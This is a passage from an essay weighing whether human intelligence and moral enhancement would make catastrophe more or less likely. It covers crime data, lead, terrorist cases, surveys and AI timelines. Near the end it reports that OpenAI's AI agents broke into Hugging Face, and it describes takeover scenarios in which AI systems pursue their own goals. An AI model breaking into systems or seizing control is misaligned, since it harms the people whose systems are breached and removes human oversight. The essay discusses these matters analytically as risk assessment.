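| Man with an average score | 5.5% |
| Man 15 IQ points higher, from the comparison of all men | 2.4% |
| Man 15 IQ points higher, from the comparison of brothers | 3.6% |

Comparing brothers probably removes a little too much of the association. Test scores are partly luck, and luck accounts for a larger share of the difference between two brothers than of the difference between two strangers. Frisell and colleagues calculated that this alone would have shrunk the coefficient toward zero, to between −0.17 and −0.14. Something brothers share, perhaps the way their parents raised them, must account for the rest of the drop.

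Brothers also differ genetically, and the same genes might make one of them both more impulsive and worse at tests. And clever offenders may be better at avoiding arrest and conviction. Even so, a man who is somewhat cleverer than his brother seems less likely to be violent, and intelligence may well be part of the reason.

Frisell and colleagues mention a possible exception. Some clinical studies suggest that among people with psychopathic personalities, the more intelligent are more violent than the less intelligent. Such people are too few to affect the national average much, but policymakers considering enhancement would have most reason to worry about them.

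### Lead and crime

Researchers cannot randomly assign children to be less intelligent, but differences in children's exposure to leaded petrol came close to random assignment. Lead damages the developing brain, and studies have linked it to lower IQ and to aggression. Sweden cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by 80% between 1973 and 1981. Lead in the air fell much more in some neighbourhoods than in others, and researchers could measure the change using moss the government had collected, because moss absorbs lead from the air.

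Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling (2020), in *Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children's Life Trajectories*, studied about 800,000 children, comparing those born in the same neighbourhood in different years. This rules out many differences between rich and poor areas as explanations for the results. Children exposed to less lead were more likely to finish secondary school and less likely to have a criminal conviction by 25. In the 2017 version of the study, reducing the lead in a child's blood from 10 to 5 micrograms per decilitre lowered the chance of a conviction for property crime by 3 percentage points.

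The fall in crime among children exposed to less lead seems to have come from better self-control rather than higher intelligence. Grönqvist and colleagues had test results from adulthood and found no consistent effect on cognitive ability at these fairly low levels of lead, but the children with less exposure grew up to be less impulsive, more conscientious and more emotionally stable. These changes are closer to the aim of moral enhancement than of cognitive enhancement. The study also concerns the removal of a poison, which is different from improving a healthy brain.

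Some researchers have credited the removal of lead with as much as 90% of the fall in violent crime. Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022), in *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*, combined 542 estimates from 24 studies and found signs of publication bias in favour of striking results. The average correlation between lead and crime was a small 0.16 after they corrected for this bias, and 0.01 when they kept only the studies whose designs best handle confounding. The published version (summarised in Higney, 2023) attributes between 7% and 28% of the fall in American homicide to lower lead pollution.

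Kim, Duffney and colleagues (2025) reviewed human and animal evidence in *Lead Exposure and Antisocial Behavior* and concluded that lead is likely to cause antisocial behaviour. Animal experiments are valuable here because researchers can assign the dose at random. Lead therefore probably increases crime, but by much less than the boldest claims suggest.

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in the United States for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. The homicide rate rose and then fell while scores kept rising. So much else changed in those decades that the trend can't show how intelligence affects violence, but a large rise in test scores evidently didn't prevent a crime wave.

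### Clever people and unwelcome numbers

Safety also depends on how well people judge evidence about shared dangers. In 2013 Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, and his colleagues reported showing about 1,100 Americans invented results from a skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

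Of the patients who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't use it. The cream can seem to work because the largest number in the table, 223, is the number of patients who used it and got better. Most participants misjudged whether the cream worked, but people who scored well on a separate test of numeracy were more likely to get it right.

Other participants saw the same numbers with different labels. The rows stood for cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns for whether crime had fallen or risen. People were more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the most numerate. Kahan argued that almost anyone will accept a first impression they like, but only people who are good with numbers can do the arithmetic needed to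 overturn one they dislike.

If this were generally true, cognitive enhancement could make political conflicts worse, including those over dangerous technology. However, the finding has not held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, using a plan registered in advance, and did not find that numerate people were more biased. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans.

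The failed replications remove a reason to fear cognitive enhancement, but they give little reason to expect benefits from it. Numerate people are better at reading a table about skin cream, and a society with more of them might make fewer honest mistakes about medicines or reactor safety. But if numeracy neither increases nor reduces political bias, people with higher IQs may disagree about guns as much as people do now.

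### Skilled attackers

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring thousands. The cult had killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto the year before. Of the five men who released the gas in Tokyo, one was a heart surgeon and three had studied physics. Aum also had trained chemists and biologists, thousands of followers and a lot of money.

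Despite its educated members and its resources, Aum was less deadly than it wanted to be. Its repeated attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for a study published in 2011. They found that the cult's strict hierarchy helped it to start its weapons programmes but distorted how it developed and assessed them, and that the police had been remarkably slow to act. Higher intelligence might have helped Aum's scientists to solve technical problems, but it is less clear that it would have made them willing to tell their leader that a project was failing.

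In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from, and some of Ivins's colleagues never believed he did it.

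If the FBI was right, the attacker worked in the profession meant to protect people from anthrax. In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed Ivins's records and reported that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. This weakens the case for Gordon and Ragonese's plan to give the first strong cognitive enhancers to carefully screened researchers.

These cases support Persson and Savulescu's premise that a few people will want to do great harm, and show that scientific training does not prevent someone from becoming one of them. There may be many more such people among the educated than one would guess from crime statistics. The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that, among Islamist extremists from Muslim countries whose university subject they could identify, nearly half had studied engineering. That may reflect engineers' temperament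 or frustrated careers rather than intelligence.

These two cases give less support to the premise that these people will be able to kill millions. Aum had skill but lacked good organisation, and the anthrax attacker probably depended on access to a specialised laboratory. Both killed far fewer people than they might have, although the anthrax attacker may not have wanted mass deaths. Two cases also can't show how often capable people plan such attacks and then give up, or how much deadlier their attacks would be with newer tools.

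### From averages to rare attackers

Most of this evidence concerns people within the normal range of ability. The highest category on the Swedish army's test starts at an IQ of about 126, so it includes both 130 and 150, the range that strong enhancement is meant to reach. The Warwick and German experiments used university students, who were probably above average, but few of them can have been in that range.

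Comparisons between people also don't separate the effects of ability from those of rank. A boy with a low score may turn to crime partly because he does worse at school than his classmates and later loses out on jobs. If everyone gained 15 points, he would think better but still be at the bottom of the class. The Swedish figures could therefore exaggerate how much crime would fall if a whole society became smarter.

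The greatest difficulty is that catastrophes may depend on people too rare to appear in these studies. If one person in ten million would try to kill millions, a register of 700,000 men has a 93% chance of containing no such person.

Greater intelligence could make people less violent on average and still increase the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that making a catastrophic weapon required the ability of someone who scores 145 on an IQ test today. Raising everyone by 15 points would increase the share of people with that ability about 17 times, from one in 740 to one in 44. Suppose also that the extra intelligence reduced the wish to attack by 35%, about as much as the comparison of brothers suggests for violent convictions. Ordinary violence would fall by about a third, but 11 times as many people would be both able and willing to make the weapon. About 17 times as many people would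 also be able to work on defences, though they would need to choose to do so, and in time.

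## Surveys of who would accept enhancement

How enhancement affects safety also depends on who accepts it. A voluntary moral enhancement would prevent attacks only if would-be attackers took it, and a popular cognitive enhancement could spread without a moral one. For example, if half of all adults took a pill for intelligence, a tenth took one for kindness, and the two choices were independent, 45% of adults would become smarter but no kinder.

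### Which traits people would change

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to change traits that they considered fundamental to who they were. Of the 19 traits they rated, listed in Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), they considered reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness the least fundamental, and empathy and kindness the most. According to Medical Xpress' *Healthy people and enhancement drugs* (2008), the most common reason for refusing a pill was that it would "fundamentally change who I am".

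Moral enhancement would therefore target the traits that people least want to change with a drug. But when an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling someone's true self rather than improving on it, people became more interested in changing fundamental traits and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones.

People seldom make moral improvement a priority, even when nobody mentions drugs. For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, the psychologists Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people how much they wanted to change various traits, using statements such as "I want to be helpful and unselfish with others". They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well what changes they would like to see in them. Reynolds (2020) reports the results for one group of participants in *When deciding how to improve our personalities*. In that group, 48% had becoming less anxious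 among their top three goals, 9% had becoming more compassionate, and 3% had becoming more moral in general. Their friends also showed little interest in making them more moral, and mostly chose changes likely to make them happier.

The pattern remained after Sun and Goodwin took people's ratings of their own traits into account, which suggests that it wasn't only because participants thought they had little left to improve. People generally wanted to improve most on the traits where they rated themselves worst, but this tendency was weaker for moral traits, which is a bigger problem for a voluntary programme. For example, someone who admits to being dishonest is less likely to want to change than someone who admits to being anxious.

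Sun and Jonathan Berman looked for the reasons in *What's In It for Me?* (2025), which reports four studies of people in Britain. Participants believed that they were already highly moral and that other improvements would do more for their happiness and goals, though they didn't expect becoming more moral to make their lives worse. Intelligence was one of the traits they expected to help most, according to London Business School's *What's in it for me?*.

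Sun and Berman found no support for the idea that people avoid moral change because moral traits are more central to who they are. This seems to contradict Riis and colleagues. The results may differ because Riis and colleagues asked about drugs, while Sun and Berman asked people to imagine having changed, without saying how. A woman might be glad to become kinder through her own efforts but feel that a pill would turn her into someone else.

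People who give moral improvement a low priority may still have some interest in it. WashU's *Motivations for taking the moral high ground* describes another of Sun's studies, in which 952 people answered questions about changes that would make them morally better. The most common goal was to become more compassionate.

### Empathy pills for bullies

People are somewhat more open to moral enhancement when someone else needs it. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public attitudes towards moral enhancement*, asked 293 Americans to read about a 13-year-old who was bullying another pupil. To increase the bully's empathy, the school offered a four-week programme of either taking a pill or playing a video game every day. Some participants imagined that their own child was involved.

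Participants were more willing to make the video game compulsory than the pill. They were also more willing to treat a child who had already bullied someone than to treat children preventively. Most people think about punishment this way, but waiting for an offence doesn't suit Persson and Savulescu's purpose, because treatment would come too late after a catastrophe that ended worthwhile life on Earth.

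Budić, Galjak and Rakić (2021), in *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*, put similar questions to 337 people in Serbia. Respondents rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7, including one that moral bioenhancement should be compulsory for criminals. In one scenario, another pupil beat the respondent's child every day, and the bully could take an oxytocin-based pill that reliably reduced violence without side effects. No such pill exists, but the scenario tested whether people would still object to moral bioenhancement if it were safe and effective.

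The respondents strongly preferred methods that didn't involve drugs. Their support for biomedical moral enhancement was slightly below the middle of the scale, with a median of 3.93 among people without a degree and 3.48 among those with an advanced degree. People who agreed that the end justifies the means were slightly more supportive. People's answers depended most on how directly the question affected them, for example whether it involved their own child.

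These figures are weak evidence about Serbians in general, because the respondents were volunteers who found the questionnaire online, 70% were women, and more than a third had advanced degrees. However, the American participants also disliked the pill.

Budić and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that people consider cognitive enhancement more acceptable when they use it themselves than when others do. Much of the demand for moral enhancement may therefore come from people who want others to take it. A voluntary programme can't meet that demand, which may make the arguments for compulsion more tempting.

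### Implants and gene editing for a better memory

People seem more willing to improve their own abilities. In *Public Attitudes Toward Cognitive Enhancement*, Fitz, Nadler and colleagues (2013) reported four experiments in which people understood the main ethical worries about cognitive enhancement but cautiously accepted it.

For the largest recent survey, reported in *Human Enhancement Technologies* (2026), Immordino, Macis and colleagues questioned 5,556 American adults in October 2025. Each person read about one imaginary technology, either an implant or gene editing, that would improve their skin, their resistance to infections, or their memory and concentration. The researchers randomly varied whether the technology would restore normal functioning or go beyond it, and whether its side effects would be mild or severe. They then asked, "If you could obtain this technology today, would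 you adopt it?" People who said no to a better memory could name the pay rise that would change their minds, or say that nothing would. Those who refused better resistance to infections could name a number of extra healthy years instead.

| What the technology would improve | Would adopt it | Would refuse it whatever the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | 48% | Not asked |
| Memory and concentration | 51% | 33% |
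| Resistance to infections | 58% | 22% |

These figures combine treatment and enhancement. The researchers' estimates imply that about 58% of people would accept an implant with mild side effects to repair a poor memory, and about 50% would accept the same implant to raise their memory above normal.

The people who refused enhancement regardless of the benefit don't seem dangerous. Almost half of them worried about playing God or crossing religious boundaries, compared with 28% of those who accepted it. If a third of the population refused cognitive enhancement on principle, the main danger might be a lasting division between enhanced and unenhanced people. In the German prisoner's dilemma experiment, players who knew they had the higher score were already less willing to cooperate.

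In an online survey of 450 German speakers, most of them students, those who scored higher on narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathic traits were more willing to improve their own thinking with methods such as drugs, brain stimulation and genetic changes. More compassionate people were less willing. The links were weak, and the three darker traits did not improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for broader personality traits. But if real customers followed the same pattern, cognitive enhancement would spread a little faster among people whom others have more reason to fear.

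Exaggerated beliefs about the drugs could also help them spread. *Pills or Push-Ups?* reports that the public overestimates how well they work, although many people disapprove of using them, especially in competitions. It adds that team members who overestimate how much a pill helps a colleague may rely on her too much and make less effort themselves. In a laboratory that handles dangerous germs, this could cause more accidents than the pill prevents.

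### Choosing a child's intelligence

Surveys about embryos concern what people would choose for their children. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, asked Americans about a service that would raise a child's chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges from 3% to 5%. Each respondent was randomly assigned to consider an SAT preparation course, polygenic screening or gene editing. Those assigned a genetic option were told to assume that it was safe and that they were already having IVF. The respondents belonged to a nationally representative panel and answered in January 2022, according to the supplementary materials.

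Roughly four in ten said they would probably use the screening, compared with about three in ten for gene editing and two thirds for the course. That is a lot of interest in a gain of two percentage points, but the question left out the price and the burden of going through IVF. The researchers warned that people might answer differently if they knew more about the technology, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

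Support is much stronger for preventing disease. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) found that three in four US adults surveyed approved of screening embryos for conditions such as diabetes, heart disease and depression. Only about a third approved of screening for traits unrelated to disease, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Study Reveals Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*.

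These opinions are easy to change. Furrer and colleagues showed a second sample a list of possible problems, including inaccurate predictions, discarded embryos and guilt if the child became ill. Some people saw the list before the other questions, and the rest saw it at the end. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that approval was 28 percentage points lower among those who saw it first, while uncertainty was 24 points higher. Most of the lost support therefore became doubt rather than opposition, and better predictions or reassuring advertisements might restore it.

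Meyer and colleagues did not ask about selecting embryos for kindness or honesty. Parents might accept this more readily than taking a pill themselves, because an embryo doesn't yet have a personality to alter. But they might also give a child's kindness the same low priority as their own, and select for intelligence because they expect it to do more for the child's happiness and success.

### Stated answers and real choices

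People risk nothing by saying yes to a hypothetical technology in a survey. In Immordino and colleagues' survey, half of the people who read about a 1% chance of severe, lasting side effects, such as neurological damage, still said they would adopt the technology. Some of them would surely change their minds if they were about to have the surgery. About a third of all respondents had never heard of human enhancement technologies before the survey. But people who refuse today might accept an implant once their colleagues have one and are getting the promotions.

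None of these surveys asked whether people would accept moral enhancement as a condition of getting cognitive enhancement, as Gordon and Ragonese's plan would require. The answer could matter more than the popularity of either one alone. An ambitious man who would never otherwise take a pill for kindness might take it if that were the only legal way to improve his memory. Or he might buy the memory drug illegally, and the more people wanted cognitive enhancement, the more profitable an illegal market would be.

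Surveys also can't show what the most dangerous people would do. People who want to kill millions are probably too rare to appear even in the Swedish army's records, let alone in a survey of 5,556 people, and any who did take part would have good reason to lie.

Majority support also doesn't show that a technology is safe. Immordino and colleagues' respondents wanted less regulation of improvements to memory and concentration than of improvements to skin, by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and they tended to favour subsidies for the memory and concentration improvements. Their ethical concerns about these improvements were mainly about whether everyone could afford them. The scenarios described better study results and careers, and did not mention that the same abilities might help someone build a weapon. About 6% of respondents wanted to ban the technology they read about, but the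 survey can't show how many would have wanted a ban after reading Persson and Savulescu's argument.

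## Strategic arguments about enhanced humans and superhuman AI

Persson and Savulescu fear what cleverer people might do to humanity, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more afraid of superhuman AI and think cleverer people might be able to make it safe. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superhuman AI made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page from the book's online supplement, proposes that the world first shut down the companies racing to build such an AI. Biologists would then make some people much more intelligent, and a large number of these people would work on alignment for years or decades.

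### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers are nowhere near solving alignment, though they don't consider it impossible. Worse, they think researchers can't reliably tell whether they have solved it. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who often believed they were about to make gold. In most sciences, experiments expose such mistakes and researchers can try again. But a superhuman AI with the wrong goals might leave nobody alive to try again, so the first serious attempt has to work.

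A hypothetical example shows how accurate researchers' judgement would need to be. Suppose that one proposed solution in 100 would work, and that researchers recognise a working one 90% of the time. If they also approve 10% of the flawed ones, only about 8% of the solutions they approve will work. If they approve just 1% of the flawed ones, the share rises to about 48%. To reach 90%, they would have to approve only 0.1% of the flawed ones.

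Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They point out that Einstein found general relativity mostly by thinking, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. But Einstein published the wrong equations in 1913 and defended them for about two years before finding the right ones. With only one attempt, he would have failed. His example shows that a very intelligent person can reach the right theory with little evidence, but not that intelligence protects people from overconfidence.

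Many AI researchers would rather let AI systems do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a machine able to solve a problem that the best humans can't would already be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answer. They expect enhanced humans to keep ordinary human motives. That doesn't settle whether enhanced humans would be more trustworthy than machines, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think it reasonable to worry that enhanced people might seize power. They would start with people who are visibly altruistic, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. This plan suits a treatment for adults better than embryo selection, because nobody can tell whether an embryo is altruistic. With embryo selection, the institution could choose only among the children once they had grown up.

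Smarter people might also help without solving alignment. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal for scientists and funders, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that such people could design better treaties and professional rules, and might speed up medicine and technology enough to leave less excuse for rushing to build superhuman AI. They think it very uncertain that enhancement would work out, and want humanity to explore other options too. They add that people who dislike the idea can still support a shutdown.

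### Reasons to expect that enhancement would help

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, worked on alignment before he turned to human enhancement. He has written one essay on why strong enhancement might reduce the risk from AI and another on why it might increase it. Both assume that superhuman AI would kill everyone unless someone solved alignment first.

The favourable essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, applies Bostrom and Ord's reversal test to AI risk, on the grounds that hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce that risk. Benson-Tilsen admits that this isn't a proof. The test is also weaker here than for intelligence in general, because a less intelligent humanity might take much longer to build superhuman AI. Someone who thinks the delay would outweigh the disadvantages can consistently say that lower intelligence would be safer.

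Benson-Tilsen next argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a scalpel can cut a patient, but a surgeon must know where to cut and what to do afterwards. It is easier to make nuclear material melt down than to get useful power from it, and easier to build a destructive AI than a reliably helpful one. He adds that developers can keep trying to build superhuman AI and learn from each failure, whereas those who want it to be safe may get only one try and have to work more from theory. He concludes that extra brainpower should help good projects more than bad ones.

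Persson and Savulescu start from almost the same premise but reach the opposite conclusion. They infer that more intelligence would enable more people to cause destruction, while Benson-Tilsen infers that destruction doesn't require much intelligence. Which of them is right probably depends on the danger. Extra intelligence mostly helps the defence against harms people already know how to cause, but it brings closer the discoveries that other harms still require. Nobody has built superhuman AI yet, and if developers still lack ideas rather than computing power, smarter people could supply those ideas.

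Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building superhuman AI. AI developers promise cures, cheap energy and longer lives. If millions of human geniuses were already producing these things, there would be less reason to risk building it. In a later essay, *FAQ*, which discusses whether AI will arrive too soon for genetic methods to help, he guesses that this effect wouldn't be very large, because many developers want money, power or status and would find another justification.

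Smarter AI researchers might also see the danger for themselves. Benson-Tilsen compares them to someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood and is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. He accepts that clever people can deceive themselves when their income depends on it, but thinks self-deception is harder when a danger feels concrete and near. If many obviously cleverer people called the work reckless, the remaining researchers might lose confidence in it.

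Dario Amodei is an awkward example for this argument because his case suggests that a very able person can take the dangers of AI seriously and still decide to build it. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he was already working on AI's risks in 2016, long before the company existed. He believes that the risks depend on how people build the technology.

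### Reasons to expect that it would hurt

*HIA and X-risk part 2* collects the arguments Benson-Tilsen thought might change his mind. He doesn't accept all of them, but says some give him real pause. Most concern how fast capability research, which aims to make AI more powerful, moves compared with alignment research and regulation.

Enhancement wouldn't help if it sped up AI capability research and alignment research equally. Suppose superhuman AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. If enhancement tripled the speed of both, they would take about 7 and 20 years, and the AI would still come first. For the solution to come first, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research more than three times as much as capability research.

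Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to expect the reverse. Capability researchers can test many ideas on existing systems, and each success suggests more, so many people can usefully work in parallel. The most important alignment problems, however, may appear only in systems that don't exist yet. Alignment researchers have to understand why earlier approaches fail before they can make progress, which takes patience, humility and a willingness to look for flaws in their own ideas. Capability research can therefore use many people who are somewhat cleverer than average, while alignment mainly needs a few who are exceptionally clever. If so, the gain of about 7 IQ points that parents can now expect from choosing among ten embryos may be the wrong kind of enhancement for alignment research.

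Money and status also draw talented people into capability research, despite years of public warnings. Companies could recruit enhanced people early, and might hurry to finish before those people replaced or stopped them. But employers can also move staff into safety work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. The increase sped up after July, when the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. How enhanced researchers would split between capability and safety work therefore depends partly on incentives that governments and companies can change.

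Regulation might fall behind because it depends less on brilliant ideas than on explaining the danger to voters and politicians and giving them time to absorb it. Most of them are already alive and would get little or no enhancement. Inspectors can find the data centres that large training runs need, but a few theorists with ordinary computers are hard to detect. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement would speed up such theoretical work the most, because it depends most on difficult ideas.

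Enhancement could also cause conflict. Countries might quarrel over it instead of negotiating about AI, or race to build AI because a rival was enhancing its children. Benson-Tilsen notes that institutions have adapted to people as they are now and might cope badly with rapid change. This may answer the reversal test by giving a reason why the present level of intelligence might be best, at least for a while. A gradual rise would give institutions more time but take longer to produce the researchers he wants.

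Benson-Tilsen defended his plan in March 2026 in *New cause area*, a post on an effective altruism forum. One commenter predicted that if Bulgarians adopted genetic enhancement and Romanians banned it, Bulgarians would come to treat Romanians as inferior. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would differ too much from one another to form a separate group, and that the technology should be cheap and available to everyone. Another commenter thought that reopening the subject would drive people away because of its association with eugenics. Benson-Tilsen opposes eugenics and wants parents rather than governments to choose, but the first commenter pointed out that he would have little say in how governments used the technology.

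The last worry is that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. Scientists would probably learn to raise IQ first, because it is relatively easy to measure. In his essay favouring enhancement, Benson-Tilsen replies that good judgement is itself a difficult mental task, so more intelligence should help with it. That may be true of working out a policy's consequences, but it is less convincing for admitting a mistake or giving up a profitable project, which people often fail to do even when they understand the problem.

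### Where the most intelligent people work now

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* raised perhaps the most serious objection to the plan. About 11 million people should have an IQ above 145 if scores follow the usual distribution worldwide, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter gave the example of Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, and argued that unfamiliarity with the subject could have explained this ten years ago but is no longer a plausible explanation. The commenter concluded that intelligence does surprisingly little for "strategic competence", the ability to recognise which problems matter most and act accordingly. If so, more intelligence might give humanity harder strategic problems without making it any better at solving them.

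Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking through the objection. He expected to keep valuing enhancement highly, but said the objection made it more important to influence other traits, for example through good parenting, and to improve enhanced children's intellectual environment. In *FAQ* he adds that wisdom, persistence and philosophical insight are probably harder to enhance than intelligence. He therefore wants enhancement to reach many people, so that some will also happen to have these qualities. If one person in 100 had the necessary judgement, regardless of IQ, about 100 of 10,000 enhanced researchers would have it.

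The objection is weaker than it looks, because almost nobody at any level of intelligence works on AI risk. Benson-Tilsen implies that about 3,000 people work on AI safety, or one in 2.7 million. If 500 of them had an IQ above 145, that would be one in 22,000 of the people at that level, more than 100 times the general rate. Intelligence could therefore have a strong effect on whether people work on AI risk, even if almost none of the most intelligent people do. But very intelligent people are surely overrepresented in capability research too, which employs many more people. The argument depends on which of the two fields an additional exceptionally able person is likely to choose, and neither the commenter nor Benson-Tilsen has figures for that.

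Recognising the right strategy isn't enough to carry it out either. A post on the same forum for effective altruists, *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make large numbers of people cooperate. A 25-year-old genius with a convincing case for a treaty would still need a government to sign it.

### The timetable

If parents choose an embryo in 2027, the child would be born in 2028 and turn 25 in 2053, but selection in 2027 can't provide strong enhancement. In the comments on his second essay, Benson-Tilsen guesses that scientists with $200 million to $1 billion could plausibly develop the techniques for strong enhancement in 5 to 10 years. The table assumes that they start in 2027.

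| | Embryo chosen | Birth | Age 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection as companies sell it now | 2027 | 2028 | 2053 |
| Strong enhancement after 5 years of development | 2032 | 2033 | 2058 |
| Strong enhancement after 10 years of development | 2037 | 2038 | 2063 |

If the strongly enhanced researchers then needed 15 years to solve alignment, they would finish between 2073 and 2078.

AI is moving much faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, they would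 reach a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028 and a 40-year career of 80,000 hours in spring 2030, when the child chosen in 2027 would be about two years old. For the child to reach 25 first, each doubling would have to take about 28 months, almost eight times as long as now.

There is good reason to doubt that the trend applies to all research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models to be useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses workplace data from OpenAI and Google to argue that real research is much messier than test tasks and that AI is progressing more slowly on it. But even those data show rapid change. The estimated share of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose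 from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Progress could still slow enough for the 2053 date to be right, but these figures show no sign that such a slowdown has begun.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI with human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects danger much sooner. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In such a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and trying to stop them would be as futile as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes it is much lower because he doesn't expect them to go that fast.

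Christiano stressed that all such numbers are subjective. In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most extreme warnings as outliers and many of their premises as hotly contested. Still, there is some evidence for the warnings. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic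 in October 2026*.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings strongly support the view that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately support the view that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it down. Such a slowdown would give human enhancement more time, but probably not decades.

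The delays AI companies now discuss are far too short for a child to grow up. Amodei proposes a law requiring a company to wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, a qualified agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate and considers a case in which six more generations of models reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, and six of 90 days would add about a year and a half. Filling the time from the end of 2029 to the end of 2053 would take about 97 waits of 90 days.

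Amodei wants the waits to slow AI development enough for people to keep control of it, not to give a new generation time to grow up. He calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead over China is large enough to make Amodei's worry manageable. He would like Amodei to say whether a pause by every country would be desirable. Yudkowsky and Soares need a pause close to that, and it would have to last through many changes of government.

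### The case for starting anyway

Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if superhuman AI arrives within 15 years, but he thinks no one should be confident that it will. In his view, current models get most of their abilities from human knowledge absorbed in training, and are still much worse than people at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. He also thinks the most important research doesn't depend on writing code, so AI that codes well won't speed it up much.

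His main reply is that a small chance of long timelines is enough to justify the work. Suppose that superhuman AI has the same chance $h$ of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived yet, that its arrival would be fatal, and that enhanced people would permanently remove the danger once they were ready. Having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 would then reduce the risk of extinction by the probability that the AI would have arrived in between:

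$$(1-h)^{40} - (1-h)^{50}$$

Benson-Tilsen gives the results for yearly chances of 5% and 10%. The other rows extend the calculation.

| Yearly chance that superhuman AI arrives | Median wait | Reduction in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
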